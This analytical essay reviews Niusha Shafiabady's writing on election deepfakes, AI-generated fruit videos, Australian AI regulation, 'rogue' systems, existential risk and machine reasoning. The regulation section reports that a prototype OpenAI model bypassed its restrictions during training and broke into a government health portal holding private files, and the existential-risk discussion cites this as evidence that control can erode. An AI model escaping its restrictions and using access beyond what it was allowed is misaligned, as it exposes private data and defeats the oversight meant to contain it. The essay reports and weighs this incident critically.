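*How to spot AI influence in Australia's election campaign* appeared in The Strategist on 14 April 2025, about three weeks before the vote. Shafiabady tells voters that odd lighting, unnatural facial movements and speech that does not match the lips can give away a deepfake (a realistic fabricated image or video). She says accounts with generic names, little personal information and repetitive posts are probably bots. She advises readers to check an endorsement on the official channels of the person who supposedly gave it.

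She also describes legitimate uses. Parties can use AI to forecast turnout, tailor messages to voters, follow public opinion and decide where to spend money. Chatbots can answer questions about how to register.

Her advice on checking sources will stay useful longer than her advice on spotting fakes, since each new generation of software makes fewer visible mistakes. The article is vague about what AI changes. Clickbait, one-sided facts and disguised advertisements all existed before generative AI. The main difference is probably that one person can now produce hundreds of versions of a post in an afternoon.

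Evidence since the election is limited. *AI False Information and Electoral Integrity Perceptions* (2025) reports that the Australian Electoral Commission identified and corrected nine significant pieces of disinformation during the campaign, a count not limited to AI. Michael West Media's *The election campaign threat that has parties worried* (2026) reports that Labor's review of its own victory found opponents had used AI to spread disinformation, including unlabelled videos and images, though this is one party's account of its rivals.

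### Fruit dramas

Shafiabady's February 2024 survey was mostly about useful applications, but her later articles are mostly about harms. The change may be partly due to the outlets, since The Strategist covers defence and security, and she had already voiced similar worries about Meta in 2023. In 2024 she wrote mainly about systems that make mistakes or are misused. After contributing to an expert panel in October 2025 and writing an essay on machine thinking in early 2026, she wrote about the harm a system can cause by doing its job too well.

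In April 2026, Shafiabady and Theresa Dicke, a professor at ACU's Institute for Positive Psychology and Education, published *Unethical brain rot*, an article on why millions of people were watching AI-generated fruit have affairs on TikTok. The short videos show fruit with human features, and many of the plots involve adultery, racism or sexual assault. One account, created on 13 March, gained 3.1 million followers in nine days and averaged 15 million views per video, according to a post quoted in Daily Dot's *AI slop videos of cheating fruit are taking over TikTok*.

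Shafiabady and Dicke base their explanation on variable reinforcement, the finding that people keep repeating an action for longer when its rewards are unpredictable. Slot machines work the same way. If every fifth video in a feed were funny, you would know after six or seven dull ones in a row that something had changed, and you would probably stop. But when one video in five is funny at random, a run of seven dull ones is quite normal, and the next one might be funny.

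The second part of the explanation is a feedback loop. TikTok's software recommends videos based on measures such as how long people watch and whether they finish. If 60% of viewers finish a fruit drama and 20% finish a documentary, the software shows the drama to more people. Other creators see the drama's success and make their own, which gives the software more fruit dramas to recommend.

Both mechanisms are clear, but they apply to any short-video feed and do not explain why people watch fruit in particular. The article suggests that the characters are strange enough to make viewers curious but not disturbing enough to drive them away, and that people judge cruelty less harshly when the victims are obviously unreal. These ideas are plausible, but the article cites no study of people watching the videos. It also uses cognitive dissonance theory to explain why viewers wait for an ending,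 but that theory is about conflict among a person's own beliefs and actions, so ordinary curiosity is a better explanation.

Shafiabady and Dicke conclude that generative systems can gradually shape behaviour, but in their account the recommendation software does most of the shaping. Generative AI mainly makes the content cheap to produce. Pugnana's *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (2026) makes the same point about similar violent trends.

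They advise readers to pause before the next video, press "not interested", turn off automatic playback and remove the app from the home screen. Most of these steps make watching slightly less automatic, which fits the diagnosis. The claim that even a brief pause "will weaken the reward loop in your brain" is more confident than the article supports.

### Republication

Her articles in The Conversation reach other sites because anyone may republish them free of charge. The Conversation's *Republishing guidelines* require outlets to credit the author and the site, and to get the author's approval for any material change to the text. More than 1,100 outlets republished articles from the Australian and New Zealand edition in 2025.

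The fruit article ran in The New Daily and a parenting magazine in Australia, and in the Indian newspaper DT Next, which shortened the headline. Open Forum, an Australian opinion site, titled it *The rotten fruit of AI slop*.

Open Forum has reposted five of her pieces, including two from The Strategist. Its repost of the fruit article begins, under her name, with a "law of human nature" that the more sophisticated a technology is, the stupider its uses will be. That sentence is not in the article itself, so an editor probably wrote it. The repost also correctly describes her as a professor at ACU and then, in the next line, as an associate professor at Charles Darwin University.

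The outlets give no view counts for her articles. The Conversation's Australian section had 135 million page views in 2025, apparently including republication, and published 4,218 articles. That averages about 32,000 views per article, but a typical article probably gets fewer, because some of the views went to older articles and a few very popular ones raise the average.

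## Her positions on extinction risk, machine thinking and regulation

In Charles Darwin University's *Discussion paper misses mark on taking AI threats seriously, expert* (18 January 2024), Shafiabady criticised the Australian government's paper on safe and responsible AI. Her main complaints were that it left out long-term threats and put too much trust in technology companies.

Her examples of long-term threats were changes in how children grow up and learn, and the loss of jobs to AI. She did not mean extinction. She thought the paper covered only problems already familiar to anyone who reads the news, such as misinformation.

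Her second complaint was about a passage saying that Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and IBM were "already adopting ethical principles". The government also planned to work with industry on voluntary watermarks to identify AI-generated material, but Shafiabady wanted the law to require them. She asked who in industry was qualified to judge whether a system is biased, arguing that many so-called experts had only learned to use toolboxes from the same big firms. The question is fair, though slightly awkward for her to ask because she developed Ai-Labz, a tool for people who don't build their own models.

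She preferred President Biden's October 2023 executive order because it specified what the US government would do. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. An act of parliament would have been a safer model, since a new government can't repeal one without parliament's approval.

### Australia's rules since 2024

Australia moved towards her position in 2024 but away from it in 2025. In September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) released a voluntary safety standard and opened a four-week consultation on mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. That November, a Senate committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses that would list general-purpose models, including large language models, as high-risk.

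In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the guardrails. According to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, it chose to rely on existing laws and promised A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute. In a July 2026 commentary for the ADM+S Centre, Henry Fraser complained that ministers had abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation". Two and a half years of consultation had found existing laws inadequate.

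By then policy was changing again. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes a speech on 15 July in which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national AI standards. The law firm expected supporting legislation in early 2027.

A security breach then made the subject more urgent. In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its restrictions during training and broke into a section of a government health statistics portal that held private files. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)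 reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory duties for companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator could impose significant penalties. White notes in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the companies would also have to publish their safety frameworks.

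None of these duties is law yet. On the day of the announcement, the government had set no date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The parliamentary committee has since made more than 40 recommendations in its final report, which Dynamic Business covered in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* on 24 November, but the government does not have to accept them.

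The November plan would give Shafiabady the enforcement she asked for in 2024, and independent evaluation would partly address her question about who checks the systems. The plan would not deal with the badly trained developers she described. A small firm that used a ready-made toolbox to build a biased hiring program would fall outside duties meant for frontier companies. Neither White nor Xinhua lists mandatory watermarks among the duties. There is no sign that her statement influenced the plan, which followed a hacking incident.

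### Systems that go "rogue"

A year after that statement, Shafiabady gave the press examples of how AI could cause serious harm. In the news.com.au article *Expert warns about ‘deadly risks’ of artificial intelligence technology going rogue*, Molloy (2025) quotes her as saying that autonomous "closed-loop" systems are especially prone to risk. In a closed loop, the system's action changes the situation, which then becomes its next input.

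Her main example is a hospital system that monitors a patient's vital signs and sets the dose of a drug. If its goal is to keep the signs stable, it may give too much of the drug. She doesn't explain how, but one possible cause is a delay before the drug takes effect. Suppose each dose lowers blood pressure by 15 points, but only after 30 minutes, and the system checks every 10 minutes and gives a dose whenever the reading is above 120. A patient who starts at 150 needs two doses. The system gives one at the start and three more, because the reading is still 150 after 10 and 20 minutes and 135 after 30. The four doses lower the pressure to 90, which may be dangerously low.

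Engineers know this problem well and can design a controller that allows for the delay. Shafiabady's more general point is harder to answer. She told Molloy that a system might pass 1,000 test scenarios and fail the next one, so a person should oversee it.

She also described a delivery drone that puts speed ahead of safety, criminals who take control of a medical assistant, and court software that repeats the biases in old records. "Rogue" is a loose word for all three. The court software would be reproducing patterns in its data, and the medical assistant would be following the criminals' instructions. None of the examples would come close to causing human extinction. Molloy writes that Shafiabady has "modelled" likely scenarios but names no study.

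Shafiabady also said the government had introduced specific guardrails for AI in health care. The general mandatory guardrails were still a proposal in January 2025, so she may have meant the voluntary standard or separate rules for medical devices.

### The panel on existential risk

In October 2025 The Conversation asked five Australian researchers whether AI poses an existential risk. Three said no, according to Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*

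| Expert | Institution | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Snoswell | Queensland University of Technology | No | Current AI only matches patterns; the risk is poor human choices |
| Niusha Shafiabady | Australian Catholic University | Yes | Growing general capability makes misuse and loss of control more likely |
| Sarah Vivienne Bentley | CSIRO, the national science agency | No | People write, fund and regulate AI, so any threat is human |
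| Seyedali Mirjalili | Torrens University Australia | Yes | People could destroy civilisation with AI weapons and surveillance |
| Simon Coghlan | University of Melbourne | No | There is little evidence that superintelligent AI is coming soon |

Shafiabady answered that today's systems are still narrow AI, without human-level intelligence. But leading models are rapidly gaining general-purpose capabilities, and she argued that this makes large-scale misuse more likely and can erode human control. A model that can help with many kinds of work can also help with many kinds of attack. She did not explain how control could erode, but her hospital example suggests that people may hand over more decisions as systems improve, and then have less chance to notice a mistake.

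She supported this with a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, whose signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She also cited surveys of machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level outcome this century was about 5%. She pointed out that the governments behind the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international agreement, had acknowledged "catastrophic" risks, and that AI laboratories were tracking hazards such as biological and cyber attacks.

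This evidence shows that many informed people take the risk seriously, but it only weakly supports any particular number. A median is the middle answer and can hide wide disagreement. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, the median is 5% and the average is about 15%. Nobody can check such guesses against past extinctions from AI, because there have been none. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2023 statement, told Fortune (2026) that the probability is "not zero" and that anything more exact would be a guess.

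Shafiabady also does not describe how misuse or loss of control would lead to a disaster that humanity could not recover from. A cyber attack that shut down a country's hospitals would be a catastrophe, but the country would recover. Mirjalili at least names one path to extinction, an arms race that ends in an AI-driven world war.

Bentley and Snoswell's argument that the danger comes from people does not refute Shafiabady, because misuse is also something people do. People also build nuclear weapons, which are still dangerous. Mirjalili also worries mainly about human choices, and he answered yes.

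Coghlan has the best case against her because he disputes the growth in capability that her argument depends on. He wrote that large language models lack reliable logical, factual and conceptual understanding, and so cannot act as humans can. He accepted that a breakthrough might change this but said nobody should assume one. He also warned that talk of superintelligence could distract people from biased decisions, lost jobs and climate change.

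Coghlan's first point was stronger in 2025 than it is now. The model that broke into the health portal did not need human-like understanding to get past its restrictions. That loss of control was small compared with the global devastation Coghlan was discussing, but it supports Shafiabady's claim that control can weaken before machines reach human level. Whether the risk distracts from present harms, as he warned, depends on what people do about it. Shafiabady asked for "red lines" that AI must not cross, rigorous testing before release and independent evaluation. Her proposals need not distract from present harms, because evaluators could test the same model for both bias and skill at hacking.

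She also discussed the subject on the Sydney radio station 2SER. The summary in *AI and the End of Humanity?* gives the questions, including whether people can keep control of what they create, but not her answers.

### Whether chatbots think

A few months after the panel, Shafiabady warned that people might mistake AI's fluency for thought. Her essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Why AI Sounds Like It Thinks And Why That Confusion Matters*, was republished by Open Forum as *Why deep mind can’t think* on 1 February 2026. She argues that large language models learn from huge amounts of text to predict likely next words, so their output can be fluent without any understanding behind it. People evolved to treat coherent speech as a sign of a mind, so they read intentions into a chatbot. They may then take its answers as authoritative, leave judgement to it and excuse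 errors as the machine's fault. In a hospital or a court, that would blur who is accountable for a decision.

The last step is only partly right, because people also defer to machines they know have no mind. Drivers follow satellite navigation down the wrong road, and a bank clerk may refuse a loan because of a credit score. Correcting people's beliefs about chatbots would not stop this by itself. A rule that a named doctor must approve each prescription would do more and would fit her demand that humans remain responsible.

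The essay also combines the claim that language models are not conscious, meaning that they have no experiences, with the claim that they do not reason. These claims need different evidence.

Shafiabady is right that fluent speech is poor evidence of consciousness, because a model that has learned from human writing will produce sentences about feelings whether or not it has any. She also writes that behaviour that looks like learning "requires only optimisation". That shows that a system could learn without being conscious, but not that every such system lacks consciousness. Her flat statement that models have no awareness therefore goes further than her argument supports.

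Her claim about reasoning is easier to test. She writes that models "are not reasoning about the world" when they answer, because they are producing the most plausible continuation of the text. But prediction can require working something out. If a text ends with "4,817 × 236 =", the right continuation is 1,136,812, and a model is unlikely to have seen that problem before. A model that repeatedly gets such problems right must be calculating somehow. Developers also train many models further to solve problems, so prediction from text is only part of how those models learn.

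Results from late 2026 are much harder to reconcile with her claim. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it before, so Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, even if it sounds right, so fluent writing alone could not have passed. Lean's community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks.

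Shafiabady's best defence is that she meant reasoning about the world. She contrasts AI with a child, who forms concepts through perception and interaction. A proof in Lean consists of symbols and fixed rules, and a program could in principle propose plausible steps and keep those the checker accepts. Alpöge also guided the approach, although Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

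This reply preserves part of her claim. The proof does not show that Claude understands what a headache is like or how a ward runs at night. But trial and error alone can't explain the proof, because there are far too many possible steps to try blindly, and choosing the promising ones is a large part of what mathematicians mean by reasoning. Human guidance is also a weaker explanation for a second result. On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. The claim that language models do not reason is therefore false in the ordinary sense of "reason", whether or not they are conscious.

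Her practical advice does not depend on the claim that machines cannot think. Most decisions in medicine and law cannot be checked the way Lean checks a mathematical proof, and a model that can prove a theorem may still invent a fact about a patient. Even a model that reasoned better than any doctor could not lose a medical licence or answer to a court, which is a better reason to keep people responsible than any supposed inability to think.

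### Extinction risk as a distraction

The essay seems to conflict with Shafiabady's answer on the panel in October 2025, when she strongly believed that AI poses an existential threat and wanted action "before it is too late". In the essay, she writes that debates about machine consciousness or human-level intelligence "distract from more immediate concerns", such as who controls AI and who is accountable for harm. Coghlan had used much the same argument against worrying about superintelligence.

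Her statements about consciousness do not contradict her warnings about risk. A terrorist could use a model to design a virus without the model being aware of anything, and the blood pressure example shows that people could also lose control of a system that has no awareness. Her statements about goals look less consistent because she seems to use the word in two senses. In the essay, she says models have no goals, and there she seems to mean conscious wishes. She also told Molloy about a hospital system with "the goal" of stable vital signs, which fits how engineers use the word, for whatever a system is set up to achieve.

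The conflict over human-level intelligence is harder to resolve. Her panel answer depends on models moving from narrow abilities towards general ones. How far they have moved affects how soon governments need red lines and how strict those should be, so by her own argument the question is urgent and practical. She may have been thinking mainly of consciousness when she called the debate a distraction, since that was the essay's subject. She may also have given the panel's question more weight because it asked directly about extinction. Either way, the essay puts present accountability first and does not mention extinction.

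### Who is responsible for layoffs

Accountability is also the theme of *AI didn’t fire you. The board did*, an article published in November 2025 by the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney. The subheading calls AI "the new excuse for redundancy", from Silicon Valley to Shanghai, and the picture caption reads "Layoffs are not dictated by algorithms; they are chosen by executives". Editors often write headlines and captions, so the exact words may not be Shafiabady's.

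The caption is right about responsibility. If software lets six people do the work of ten, the board can dismiss four of them, keep all ten and produce more, or shorten everyone's hours. "Excuse" is a stronger claim, because it implies that AI was not the real reason for the cuts. Supporting that claim would take evidence from each company, such as whether it was already losing money or whether the software did the work of the people who left. In January 2024 Shafiabady had said that AI "will be displacing many jobs", which leaves out the executives who make the decision.
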